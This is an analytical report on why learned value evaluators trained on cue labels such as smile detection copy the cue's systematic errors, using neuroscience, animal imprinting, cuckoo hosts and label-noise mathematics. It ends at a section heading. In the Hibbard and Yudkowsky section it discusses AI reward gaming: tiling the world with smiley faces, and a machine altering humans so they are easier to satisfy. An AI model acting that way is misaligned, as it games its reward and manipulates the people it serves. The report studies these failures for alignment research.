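# How concept-level value evaluators inherit blind spots from cue-level labels

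## Cue detectors, concept evaluators and the reason for combining them

An agent that learns from experience needs an internal signal of which situations are good and which are bad. In animals, pain and the taste of sugar are such signals. Reinforcement-learning systems learn to repeat whatever earns a numerical reward, and their designers have to supply that signal. This is easy for a low battery, because a sensor can measure its voltage. It is harder for whether another person means well, because that is a judgement about the person's mind, which no sensor measures.

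Two kinds of detector can substitute for the missing sensor. A *cue detector* is a simple, fixed or nearly fixed detector that responds to low-level sensory patterns, such as a smile shape or a looming object. A *concept evaluator* is a learned detector that takes the agent's abstract representations (its working model of who is present and what they want) as input and scores a state that matters to the agent's values, such as being safe or liked. The running example is an agent that values goodwill. Its cue detector finds smiles in the camera image, and its concept evaluator scores "this person means me well".

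Some designs include both a smile detector and a concept evaluator, and use each to check the other. That helps only if the two make different mistakes. There is reason to expect that they won't, because the concept evaluator needs training labels and the smile detector is the most convenient source of them. There seems to be no published experiment on the whole arrangement, so the evidence comes from research on its parts, including animal learning, machine learning from unreliable labels, and panels of AI judges.

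### What each detector gets wrong on its own

Anyone can fake a smile, and a person who intends harm has every reason to do so after noticing that the agent responds well to smiles. An agent that earns reward for smiles will also look for easy ways to get them, and a drawing of a face may be enough. The detector also misses goodwill that comes without a smile, from a tired friend or a surgeon in a mask. Because the detector is fixed, it never gets better at any of this, but it also works from the first day, and nothing the agent later learns or wants can change it.

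The concept evaluator can draw on everything the agent knows, including that this man lied last week and that he smiled just before he asked for money. But its input is the agent's beliefs, and the agent has some influence over those. If the thought "she means me well" brings reward, so do the trains of thought that lead to it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that people mostly can't change their beliefs directly to get this reward. On his account, someone who knows that a friend is unhappy cannot simply decide to think her happy, because the brain's world-model learns by prediction and not by reward. He grants that people can still do it indirectly, by no longer looking at the awkward evidence or by asking someone who is sure to reassure them. An evaluator that receives only the conclusion cannot distinguish a belief reached this way from one reached honestly.

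A designer therefore has good reason to use both a cue detector and a concept evaluator. A *cross-check* either requires the two to agree or raises an alarm when they disagree. If they must agree, a con man needs both a convincing smile and a known record that doesn't give him away, and an agent that has talked itself into feeling liked still needs to see a smile on a real face. However, the agent then assigns no value to goodwill that comes without a smile. An alarm avoids this problem, but a person or another process has to respond to it. Both versions are useful in *conflict cases*, where the cue is present without the concept or the concept without the cue, as when a hostile person smiles. When a friendly person smiles, either detector would be enough on its own.

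Byrnes sketches a similar arrangement for small children's fear of strangers. A hardwired detector of nearby adults triggers fear by default, but the fear circuit switches off if the child's learned predictors forecast safety and comfort. He offers this as practice with the algorithms and doesn't insist that children work this way. Because the learned predictors can override the cue, the arrangement is less strict than a cross-check, but it depends just as heavily on those predictors having learned from a reliable source.

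### Why the concept evaluator learns from the cue

A learning system builds its concepts by finding patterns in its input, and then patterns among those patterns, without labelling any of them. After enough experience, the goodwill agent may well have an internal pattern that is active when people mean well towards it, but the designer can't know in advance which pattern that will be, or whether one will form. Connecting unlabelled internal patterns to the things they stand for is a form of the *symbol-grounding problem*, a name that an essay in the magazine Asterisk traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

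Byrnes has worked out in some detail how a brain might get around the problem. In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), part of his series on brain-like AI, he divides the brain into two parts according to whether they learn from scratch. The *Learning Subsystem*, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits for reflexes, drives and the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

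Each subsystem has its own senses, and Byrnes argues that it needs them. A mouse that sees a dark blob expanding overhead should run, because the blob is often a bird. The genome can't wire the mouse's visual cortex to its running circuit, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome doesn't determine which neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding blobs. The mouse therefore needs a second, cruder visual system whose layout is the same in every mouse. That system, centred on the superior colliculus in the brainstem, is a set of cue detectors in the sense used here.

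Such a circuit can be crude. Byrnes's spider detector, for example, responds to fairly simple patterns of shape and skittering motion. We can call it a venomous-spider detector because venomous spiders are why it evolved, but by that description it makes errors. It gives false positives for centipedes and harmless spiders, and a false negative when it fails to fire at a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

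People also tense up when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them, and no blob detector can manage that. Byrnes's explanation is a small supervised-learning circuit that he describes in *The Short-Term Predictor* (revised 2026). It has three connections:

- The *context* is whatever information the circuit can draw on, including the abstract concepts of the Learning Subsystem. Much of it can be irrelevant.
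- The *output* is the circuit's prediction.
- The *supervisor* is the signal that arrives a moment later and shows what the output ought to have been.

Byrnes gives the example of a golfer who keeps hearing a shout of "fore" half a second before a ball hits him in the face. In a toy version of the circuit, the brain strengthens the connection to the output from context lines that tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does. Soon the shout alone makes the golfer flinch. A hardwired circuit could also trigger flinching at any rapidly growing blob, and Byrnes sees the two as complementary. The hardwired circuit works from birth, while the learned one can pick up cues that no ancestor ever met and respond to learned concepts such as "I am playing golf right now", which the genome cannot address.

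This partly solves the grounding problem, because nobody has to specify which internal pattern means "spider". When the spider detector fires, the predictor searches the context for whatever was active at the time, and the spider concept becomes linked to fear. In this report, the predictor is a concept evaluator and the supervisor's signal is a *cue label*, the output of a cue detector used as the training target for another detector.

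Training compares the predictor's output *f(z)* for a context *z* with the cue label *c*, and adjusts *f* to shrink the gap. This rule doesn't take into account whether a venomous spider is actually present. Byrnes calls the supervisor "ground truth", as is usual in machine learning, and the term fits his purposes because the predictor is meant to anticipate the body's own reaction. If the body is about to recoil from a centipede, a predictor that forecasts the recoil is right. But if a designer uses the same output to judge whether something is dangerous, every centipede in the training history counts as a wrong label, and so does every motionless spider that the detector missed.

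All this is Byrnes's hypothesis, and a sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In his account of how people read one another's feelings, the labels come from the observer's own bodily state, and he doesn't propose training an evaluator of goodwill on smiles. But the argument for needing some supervisor doesn't depend on the neuroscience. Any designer who has unlabelled learned concepts and a working smile detector will be tempted to use the detector to supply the labels.

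### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The worry about giving in to that temptation predates Byrnes's work. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws could never constrain a very intelligent machine, because they are ambiguous and the machine would find the loopholes. He wanted to give it emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as the source of reward. In a less often quoted step, the complex machines would learn to predict *future* human happiness and treat those predictions as values too. The recogniser is a cue detector. The predictor comes close to a concept evaluator that learns from it, since the recogniser is the plan's only means of determining whether a given person is happy. Hibbard did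 see some dangers, warning for instance that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people, and he wanted the machine to learn measures of health and wealth as well.

By May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a recogniser as well as people would, in a message quoted in Hibbard's mailing-list reply. A 2006 draft book chapter replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces tiling the galaxy. In a message of 5 June 2006, Hibbard protested that a civilisation able to build a superintelligence could surely build a recogniser that outperforms people and isn't fooled by a smiley. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

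Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing discrimination from classification, first in a message of 12 June 2006 and then at length in *Magical Categories* (2008). A machine can tell two images apart using only the images, but deciding whether both or only one should count as a "smile" requires something the images don't contain. He imagines training data with three human smiles marked positive and assorted frowns, cats, boats and cars marked negative. The machine later encounters a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits the training data classifies it as a smile and another doesn't, so even a machine that can distinguish it perfectly from a human smile needs some other basis for choosing between the rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting those forms into two classes. Which of the rules that fit the training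 data the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others.

He illustrates this with a story about an army neural network that learned to find camouflaged tanks. It sorted 100 held-out photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and the story may not be true. It still illustrates a *spurious correlate*, a feature that occurs with the target in training but does not determine whether the target is present.

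Yudkowsky is right that more intelligence doesn't add information to the labels. But his argument shows only that the labels don't settle how to group the cases, not that a capable learner will group them badly. A learner whose inductive bias resembles ours might group them as we would, and we would need experiments to find out how often that happens.

Hibbard also had a reply that didn't depend on the recogniser's quality. By 2004 he had dropped the hard-wired version. In the newer design, which he quoted to Yudkowsky, one set of processes keeps relearning to recognise humans and their happiness, "reinforced by agreement from the currently recognized set of humans", and another learns behaviour from the result. This is an improvement because people can now object. Yudkowsky thought it only moved the problem from tiny smiling faces to tiny loudspeakers chirping approval. By Hibbard's own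 description, the recogniser is corrected by the people it currently recognises, so the correction is not quite an *independent label*, a judgement of the true state that neither the cue detector nor anything trained on it produced.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually conceded a different mistake. A machine rewarded for human satisfaction would alter humans to make them easier to satisfy, which he thought made the smiley-face argument moot. A perfect recogniser would not fix this flaw. An agent that produced real goodwill by tampering with people would pass any cross-check, because both detectors would be correct.

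In Yudkowsky's example, the machine's training labels are all correct but too few to settle the new cases. The goodwill agent is worse off in one respect, because a smile detector that labels for goodwill gets some of the *training* cases wrong, so a learner can fail by fitting its data too faithfully. The error may take a long time to show. Yudkowsky remarks that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would "appear to work correctly during its childhood", while it can make people smile only by pleasing them. Conflict cases become common once the agent, or someone who wants something from it, can produce the cue without the thing it stands for.

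### Training on the cue and calibrating on it

A designer trains the concept evaluator to predict the smile detector's output from the agent's abstract representations. Where smiles and goodwill occur together, the evaluator learns something that works for both. Where hostile people smile, those cases are labeled "goodwill", and an evaluator that fits the labels closely gives the same answer. The result is an *inherited blind spot*, a class of cases the evaluator gets wrong because the cue labels it learned from were wrong there. When a hostile person smiles at the finished agent, the smile detector and the evaluator give the same wrong answer, a *joint failure*. This meets the agreement requirement, so the error goes unflagged. A designer who takes their agreement as confirmation will trust the stranger more than the smile detector alone would have justified.

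A designer can also use cue labels just to calibrate an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator learned what goodwill is from independent labels, and its scores rank people sensibly but have no natural scale, so a 7 could mean "probably friendly" or "almost certainly friendly". *Calibrating* on the cue means fitting a rising curve from score to probability, so that the probability at each score matches how often the smile detector fires there. The curve can't change the ranking. If the evaluator ranked the smiling con man below the scowling friend, he stays below. But the probabilities can be too high or too low overall. Among people who smile out of politeness, smiles are more common than goodwill, so the curve comes out too high and people of doubtful goodwill cross the threshold whether they smile or not. This error doesn't single out the cases where the smile detector is wrong, as training on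 the cue can. That protection holds only if the score is the curve's sole input. If the designer adds the face as an input, or tries a dozen evaluators and keeps the one that agrees best with the smile detector, the cue again determines what the evaluator responds to.

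## Learned recognition in animals that starts from a simple cue

A gosling has to recognise its mother within a day or so of hatching, but its genes can't encode her individual appearance. Young geese and chickens learn to recognise their mothers through *filial imprinting*, in which they become attached to a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching and follow it. In nature that object is almost always the mother, but a gosling that hatches away from her may follow another animal, a boot or a box.

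Imprinting is probably the closest natural analogue to a concept evaluator that learns from cue labels. The bird starts with a crude visual preference and later develops a learned recogniser, and experimenters have manipulated both.

### A gosling that follows a boot

As an exercise for his model of the brain, Byrnes sketched how imprinting might work in a gosling. In his sketch, a learned evaluator, which is a short-term predictor, scores how strongly the current scene means "mommy". It learns only between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, while a simple image processor in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, applies a rough test for mother-like objects. When an object passes, the processor sends a supervisory signal, and the evaluator adjusts its connections to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. After this critical period, the error signal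 stays at zero, so the evaluator stops changing permanently. Its output goes to hardwired circuits that reward the gosling for being near the imprinted object, looking at it and planning to get there.

This works very well if the mother is present during those three hours. The evaluator can learn details of her appearance that the rough test ignores. Although it was trained on cue labels, it may then be able to distinguish her from other geese, which the processor can't do.

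If only a boot is present, the processor fires at the boot, and the evaluator learns the boot as thoroughly as it would have learned the mother, so it inherits the processor's blind spot. Because the evaluator is more selective than the processor, it also makes an error that the processor would not have made. When the mother walks past the next day, she still passes the processor's rough test for a mother-like object, but the evaluator gives her a low score because she doesn't look like a boot.

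Byrnes considers the sketch plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know if it is correct, and he later called his remarks on geese casual speculation. The sketch is useful because it states precisely how an error could pass from one detector to the other, but it isn't evidence that geese work this way.

One reader objected that the learning shouldn't stop after three hours, which is too short to learn the mother's voice and smell. A gosling that already knows her by sight could learn these whenever she is in view. The reader added that a frozen evaluator might slowly lose accuracy as the rest of the brain changes how it represents things. Byrnes replied that brains may not have this second problem, because new learning overwrites old learning less in brains than in artificial networks. If they do have it, he doubted that the gosling could solve it directly, because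 it has no independent ground truth to learn from. He imagined a rule by which an evaluator that is more than 95% confident it is seeing "mommy" updates itself to be 100% confident. He wasn't sure whether this would keep the evaluator pointed at the real mother as the representations shift, or make it drift until it fires at odd patterns in noise. He also suggested that imprinting might fade with age and give way to something else, such as a desire to be with familiar geese.

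The good outcome helps only a gosling that imprinted on its mother. With the same rule, a gosling that imprinted on a boot would add the smell of leather and the sound of footsteps to "mommy". The evaluator's confident output is not an independent label, so learning from it can't replace a wrong standard, though it can preserve a correct one.

In another discussion with Byrnes, a commenter doubted that labels from a crude detector would be enough to train a good recogniser. The commenter suggested that the learner also require a close resemblance to the examples from training. A dog or a stuffed toy that turned up later might trigger a crude cat detector, but the learned recogniser would reject it as too unlike the cats it was trained on. This protects against impostors that arrive after the critical period, but not against a boot that was there from the start.

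### What newborn infants look at

Psychologists proposed a two-part arrangement long before Byrnes's sketch. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) argued that infants are born with some information about the layout of a face, which they named CONSPEC, and that a separate system, CONLERN, learns from experience what faces look like. They wanted to explain why newborns follow a face-like pattern with their eyes, yet one-month-olds show no preference for faces when looking at pictures and two-month-olds do.

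In one of their experiments, 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old, lay on an experimenter's lap while she moved head-shaped boards in an arc above them. She had shuffled the boards and could see only their blank backs. The babies turned their eyes an average of 48° to follow a schematic face, 40° for a face with scrambled features and 21° for an empty outline. A second experiment, with 41 newborns, included a board with just three dark squares where the eyes and mouth would be. The babies followed the full face a little further than the squares, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Morton and Johnson concluded that three blobs in the right places may be all that CONSPEC specifies. This is the simplest reading, but it isn't secure, because the babies followed the squares no further than the same squares upside down.

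Other things besides CONSPEC direct a newborn's attention. Morton and Johnson found that newborns responded far more strongly to a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than to the schematic face.

To find out whether infants have two systems or a single one that fades and returns, they tested older infants by two methods. Five-week-olds in a slowly rotating chair turned further to keep a face in view than they did for three altered versions of it. Five-week-olds who only looked at the same pictures spent about equal time on each. At ten weeks, infants preferred faces in the looking test but not in the chair. A single system that was stronger or weaker at different ages would not produce this pattern. However, the looking test had only 14 or 15 infants in each age group, so the lack of a preference at five weeks is weak evidence on its own. Morton and Johnson assigned CONSPEC to structures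 below the cortex, probably including the superior colliculus, and CONLERN mainly to the cortex.

Morton and Johnson discuss an awkward result that other researchers had reported. Infants less than two days old, shown their mother and a stranger with similar hair and complexion, looked at the mother about 60% of the time. This preference appeared much earlier than CONLERN was supposed to influence behaviour. Morton and Johnson suspected that the babies were using hairstyle or the outline of the head, and one-month-olds did lose the preference when they saw both women in profile. If they are right, the infant's first recogniser of its mother relies on a spurious correlate and will fail when she cuts her hair.

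The theory leaves open how CONSPEC influences what CONLERN learns, and inherited error depends on that influence. Morton and Johnson considered a "learn now" signal that CONSPEC sends whenever something face-like appears, which is close to Byrnes's supervisor. They also considered a filter that lets only face-like input reach CONLERN, and a single mechanism that experience refines. They thought the simplest possibility was that the two systems have no internal connection. In that case, CONSPEC turns the baby's eyes towards faces, and an ordinary learning system learns about whatever the baby looks at. The infant data were evidence against a single mechanism but couldn't distinguish among the other possibilities.

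### Chicks, red boxes and stuffed hens

Chicks provide better evidence, because an experimenter can control everything they have ever seen. *The two-process theory of face processing*, a review by Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), reports that with no hen around, a chick will imprint on virtually any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox. Red boxes and blue balls work well. But chicks also have a more specific, unlearned preference. Johnson and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark and then gave them a choice between a stuffed hen and objects made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks favoured the features of the head and neck in their correct arrangement. The heads of other bird species attracted them equally well, and even a stuffed polecat can satisfy the preference.

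In newer work, chicks with no visual experience also prefer a stuffed young chick to a scrambled one, so the cue doesn't seem specific to mothers or even to adults. They also favour hollow objects, upward motion and the movement patterns of living things. A hen has several of these features, which may be why such loose preferences are enough for a chick to find her in a farmyard.

Brain lesions separate the innate preference from the learned one. Damage to IMM, a region of the chick's forebrain, severely impairs a learned preference for a red box but doesn't affect the innate attraction to heads and necks. Chicks that have imprinted on a stuffed hen lose only a little of their preference after the same damage, presumably because the innate attraction still draws them to the hen.

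These findings don't fit well with one step of Byrnes's sketch. A rotating red box has no head or neck, so the chick's best-documented cue detector doesn't respond to it, but the chick learns it anyway. Chicks can also learn artificial objects after the head-and-neck preference has appeared, so the preference isn't a strict filter. Johnson and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with a preference that only steers the chick towards hen-like things. On that account, the cue selects the training examples but doesn't label them. The boot-following gosling had no mother for its cue to detect, so it learned from what was available rather than inheriting a false positive.

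Byrnes could reply that some cruder test, perhaps of size and movement, sends a training signal for boxes and boots. The experiments don't exclude that, and geese may differ from chickens. But the two accounts call for different remedies. If the bird imprinted on the boot because the boot passed the test, a stricter test would prevent that. If the learning system learns whatever the bird looks at, a bird in a room with only a boot would still imprint on it, however strict the test.

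Chicks also differ from the sketch in how easily a mistake can be undone. Their preferences are much easier to reverse after exposure to an artificial object than after exposure to a living or stuffed hen. Morton and Johnson's explanation is that the innate preference keeps influencing the chick's behaviour. A chick that has learned a red box is still innately drawn to a hen, whereas in a chick that has learned a hen, both the innate and the learned preference favour the hen over the box. If so, the innate preference partly corrects the learned recogniser's mistake, because it influences behaviour separately and learning hasn't altered it. Morton and Johnson couldn't rule out the alternative, that chicks simply learn hens more efficiently than boxes.

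Ducklings don't always prefer their mother under natural conditions either. According to *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*, ducklings in a simulated nest imprinted on the hen by sight only after leaving the nest. Some ducklings, including those reared with stuffed ducklings instead of live siblings, preferred the stuffed ducklings to the hen.

### Why a cuckoo's host may do better not to learn

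The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes the host's eggs and any chicks out of the nest. Its foster parents then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight. Many hosts are quite good at rejecting eggs that look wrong, so it seems odd that they accept a chick that looks nothing like their own.

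In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation for why hosts learn to recognise eggs but not chicks. As Davies (1999) explains it in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the difference lies in what the nest contains when a host first breeds. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like and later reject eggs that differ. If a cuckoo lays in a host's first clutch, the host learns the cuckoo's egg along with its own and accepts both kinds from then on. This harms the host, but it still recognises its own eggs. A cuckoo chick, however, is alone in the nest, so a host that learned from that brood would learn only the cuckoo and would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

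Two experiments in *Constraints on Egg Discrimination and Cuckoo Host Coevolution* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1995) support the part of this account about eggs. A host's earlier exposure to its own eggs affected which eggs it rejected. Acceptance was also more common in the middle of the season, when more of the breeding females are young.

A simplified calculation shows why a host can raise fewer young if it learns to recognise its chicks. Suppose that a reed warbler breeds four times, raising four young from each ordinary nest and none from a parasitised one. Davies reports that cuckoos parasitised 22% of the nests at his fenland sites in 1985. At that rate, a host that accepts every chick can expect 4 × 4 × 0.78, or about 12.5 young. A host that learns from its first brood has a 22% chance of learning the cuckoo chick and never raising any of its own. Otherwise, it raises four young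 from the first brood and an average of 3.12 from each later one. Overall, it can expect 0.78 × (4 + 3 × 3.12), or about 10.4 young.

This gives the learner no credit for recognising later cuckoos. By the time there is a cuckoo chick to recognise, the host's own brood is dead, but abandoning the chick saves effort and may leave time to nest again. Let that saving be worth *b* young. For a parasitism rate *p* and *n* broods in a lifetime, the learner's expected total minus the accepter's comes to

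(*n* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*b* − 4).

This is positive only if *b* is greater than 4, so abandoning one cuckoo would have to be worth more than a full brood of the host's own young. The parasitism rate and the host's lifespan don't change this threshold. When cuckoos are rarer, fewer hosts learn the wrong chick, but those that learned the right one also meet fewer cuckoos to reject. The result depends on the host learning only from its first brood. A host that could revise its standard after later broods would lose much less.

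The parasitism rate does matter for eggs. Davies and his colleagues estimated that a reed warbler trying to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg makes a mistake 30% of the time. In a parasitised nest, trying still saves 1.75 eggs on average, while accepting saves none. In an unparasitised nest, trying leaves 3.6 eggs instead of 4, because the host sometimes throws out its own. Rejection is therefore the better choice only if cuckoos parasitise more than about 19% of nests. The rate at Davies's sites was above that in 1985 but only 9% the next year, and it was 6% across Britain. The warblers rejected only 3% of well-matched model eggs, but 56% when the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. The hosts evidently use the presence of a cuckoo as evidence, and that evidence doesn't depend on their learned picture of an egg.

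### Hosts that do reject chicks

Lotem's model is hard to test because it explains why a behaviour is missing, as Peter Ryan notes in the magazine Africa – Birds & Birding. Researchers can instead study how birds that do recognise their chicks learn to do so. American coots often lay eggs in one another's nests. Shizuka and Lyon moved chicks between nests and found that parents use the first chick to hatch as the standard for judging later ones. When the experimenters made the first chick another coot's, the parents discriminated against their own young.

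This is the most direct demonstration of an inherited error among the animal studies covered here, because the experimenters changed the training example and the parents' later judgements changed with it. The simple cue is hatching order, which usually works because coots seldom lay in another coot's nest until the owner has laid some eggs there, so the owner's chicks tend to hatch first.

Some hosts of true cuckoos also reject chicks, which at first seems to contradict the model. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia often abandon nests that contain a bronze-cuckoo chick. Fairy-wrens breed in cooperative groups, so a naive bird is less likely to learn the wrong chick, and experienced breeders are better than novices at distinguishing a cuckoo from a lone fairy-wren chick. They also seem to treat the presence of only one chick as a reason to abandon the nest. This rule works against cuckoos even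 if the birds haven't learned what a chick looks like, but it also means they often reject their own chick when only one egg hatches. Large-billed gerygones, another Australian species, ignore cuckoo eggs but remove the chicks, which Ryan says current theory can't explain.

*Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) reports that even reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks, and proposes that parents can respond to a cuckoo without recognising it. This narrows Lotem's claim but doesn't refute it. A response that doesn't use a learned standard can't be misled by a wrong one, but his argument is about hosts that do learn a standard from their first brood.

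### Growing up in the same home

People can't see genetic relatedness, so they too need a cue for who their siblings are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed in 2007 that the mind estimates relatedness partly from how long two children live in the same household. An older child has a better cue, the sight of its own mother caring for the newborn. In the researchers' surveys, younger siblings who had lived with a brother or sister for longer reported helping that sibling more and feeling a stronger aversion to sex with them. For older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby, how long they had lived together made little difference.

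The household cue is wrong when unrelated children grow up together. The usual example is the Israeli kibbutz, where children from different families once lived in communal children's houses. Researchers reported that these peers rarely married each other, although everybody knew they weren't siblings. If early closeness is the reason, as the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck's theory of incest avoidance implies, the cue's error can persist even when people know the truth. Byrnes has said that this effect might work like his imprinting sketch, though not necessarily.

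The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai dispute the kibbutz evidence. They interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found that many remembered attraction or indifference towards their peers, not aversion. They put more weight on group cohesion. The sibling surveys are also correlational, and children who live together for longer have more time to become fond of each other and to absorb the taboo. This doesn't easily explain why the shared years mattered so little to older siblings. Still, the human case is weaker evidence for inherited error than the coots are, because no experimenter assigned the children to their households.

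### When a wrong example does lasting damage

The crudeness of the cue seems to matter less than what else the animal can learn from. A host that learns from a clutch containing a cuckoo's egg ends up with a standard that is too broad, while one that learned from a lone cuckoo chick would exclude its own young. A bird can also limit these errors if it has a source of information that the learned standard doesn't control, such as a chick's persistent attraction to heads or the sight of an adult cuckoo at the nest.

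These findings apply only partly to an evaluator of goodwill. The birds learn what an individual, an egg or a brood looks like, which is far simpler than judging whether someone means well, and none of these experiments tested a cross-check. The birds also learn from very few examples. A gosling alone with a boot has only the boot to learn from, so it has no correct examples to compare with the wrong one.

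## Why a learner copies a cue's systematic errors and drops its random ones

The goodwill agent may learn from thousands of encounters, most of which the smile detector labels correctly. The correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones if nothing in the evaluator's input predicts the errors, but if something does, the evaluator can learn to reproduce them.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) divides labelling errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and don't push the labels in any particular direction. Systematic errors depart from the intended meaning in a consistent way, as when a labeller keeps misclassifying the same topics. A smile detector makes a random error when a passing shadow hides a real smile, and a systematic error when a salesman's posed smile sets it off every time.

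### What the training loss rewards

In one encounter, the evaluator's input *x* is the agent's beliefs about who is present, what they have done and how they look. The cue label *c* is 1 if the smile detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator outputs a probability *f*(*x*). Designers commonly train it with *log loss*, which is −log *f*(*x*) when *c* = 1 and −log(1 − *f*(*x*)) when *c* = 0. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the detector fires and 4.6 if it doesn't.

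Suppose that many encounters share the same input, and that the smile detector fires in a fraction *q* of them. If the evaluator outputs *p* for all of them, its average loss is

*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest at *p* = *q*. Given enough data to estimate *q* for every input, and enough capacity to give every input its own output, the evaluator ends up with

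*f*(*x*) = P(*c* = 1 | *x*),

the probability that the smile detector fires, given the input. The person's actual attitude appears nowhere in the calculation. Squared error has the same minimum, so changing the loss in that way would not help.

An agent that pays attention to faces will usually have "he is smiling" among its beliefs. If the input determines whether the smile detector fires, *q* is 0 or 1 for every *x*, and the best fit is the detector itself. The concept evaluator is then a second copy of that detector and reproduces all its errors.

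Random errors behave differently. Suppose that the detector gives the wrong answer at a rate *r*, whether or not the person means well, and let *g*(*x*) be the true probability of goodwill given the input. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula for the probability of a corrupted label. In this case it becomes

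*f*(*x*) = (1 − *r*) × *g*(*x*) + *r* × (1 − *g*(*x*)),

which rearranges to

*f*(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2*r*) × (*g*(*x*) − ½).

As long as *r* is below one half, *f* and *g* are on the same side of one half, so an agent that treats people as friendly whenever *f* exceeds one half makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Menon and colleagues show that *r* can differ from one input to another, provided that it stays below one half everywhere. The detector could be wrong 45% of the time in dim light and 2% of the time in daylight without changing the agent's decisions.

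The guarantee holds only for a threshold of one half. A wary agent might want to trust people only when goodwill is more than 90% probable. If *r* is 10%, *f* never rises above 0.9, even for someone who is certainly a friend, so an agent that requires *f* to exceed 0.9 will trust nobody. To require a probability of goodwill above *t*, the agent should set the threshold on *f* at *t* + *r*(1 − 2*t*), which is 0.82 here. If the error rate varies with the input, so does the correct threshold, and a designer who doesn't know the rates can't set it.

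Random errors also make learning slower. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures the useful information in noisy labels by the *relative signal strength*. With two classes, this is the ratio of *f*(*x*) − ½ to *g*(*x*) − ½, or zero if the two have opposite signs. For random flips it equals 1 − 2*r*, so a 40% error rate leaves a fifth of the signal. The paper's bound on the error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the signal and to the square root of the number of examples. At a 40% error rate, the same guarantee would need about 25 times as many examples as with error-free labels.

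### A thousand encounters

In this example, a smile detector makes both systematic and random errors. The agent has 1,000 encounters, half of them with people who mean well. In 460 of the friendly encounters the person smiles in the ordinary way, and the detector fires on 450. The other 40 are with deadpan friends, and it fires on none. In the unfriendly encounters, 80 people pose a smile, and the detector fires on all of them. It also fires on 20 of the other 420, who aren't smiling.

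Suppose the evaluator's input shows which of these four groups an encounter belongs to, but contains nothing that predicts which 10 ordinary smiles the detector will miss or which 20 unsmiling people will trigger it.

| Encounter | Number | Detector fires | Detector's errors | *f*(*x*) | Evaluator's answer | Evaluator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, ordinary | 460 | 450 | 10 | 0.98 | goodwill | 0 |
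| Friendly, deadpan | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | no goodwill | 40 |
| Unfriendly, posed smile | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 | goodwill | 80 |
| Unfriendly, other | 420 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 | no goodwill | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 150 | | | 120 |

The evaluator corrects the detector's 30 random errors but keeps its 120 systematic ones, so its error rate is 12%, against 15% for the detector. It is right on all 880 encounters where smiles and goodwill go together and wrong on all 120 where they conflict. A designer who tested both on independent labels would see that the evaluator was more accurate and might wrongly conclude that it had learned what goodwill is. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the two would miss all 120 shared errors, because they disagree only on the 30 encounters where the evaluator is right and the detector is wrong.

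The evaluator's confidence doesn't help identify these errors either. The evaluator assigns a probability of 1 to the posed smiles and 0.98 to the ordinary friends, because the detector occasionally misses a real smile but never misses a posed one.

A million encounters in the same proportions would produce the same values of *f*. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar limit for learners in general. If the labels carry little or no signal in a share *ε* of cases, no method that learns only from those labels can guarantee an excess error below *ε*/2 in a two-class problem. Here *ε* is 12%, so the limit is 6%. A learner could reach it by guessing at random on the conflict cases if it knew which they were. With plentiful data, ordinary training that ignores the label errors has an upper bound on excess error close to *ε*, so more elaborate methods have little room to improve the guarantee. The limit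 applies to the worst case, and a learner whose inductive bias suits a particular problem can do better, as some strong models do when they learn from weaker ones.

### The same error can be random for one evaluator and systematic for another

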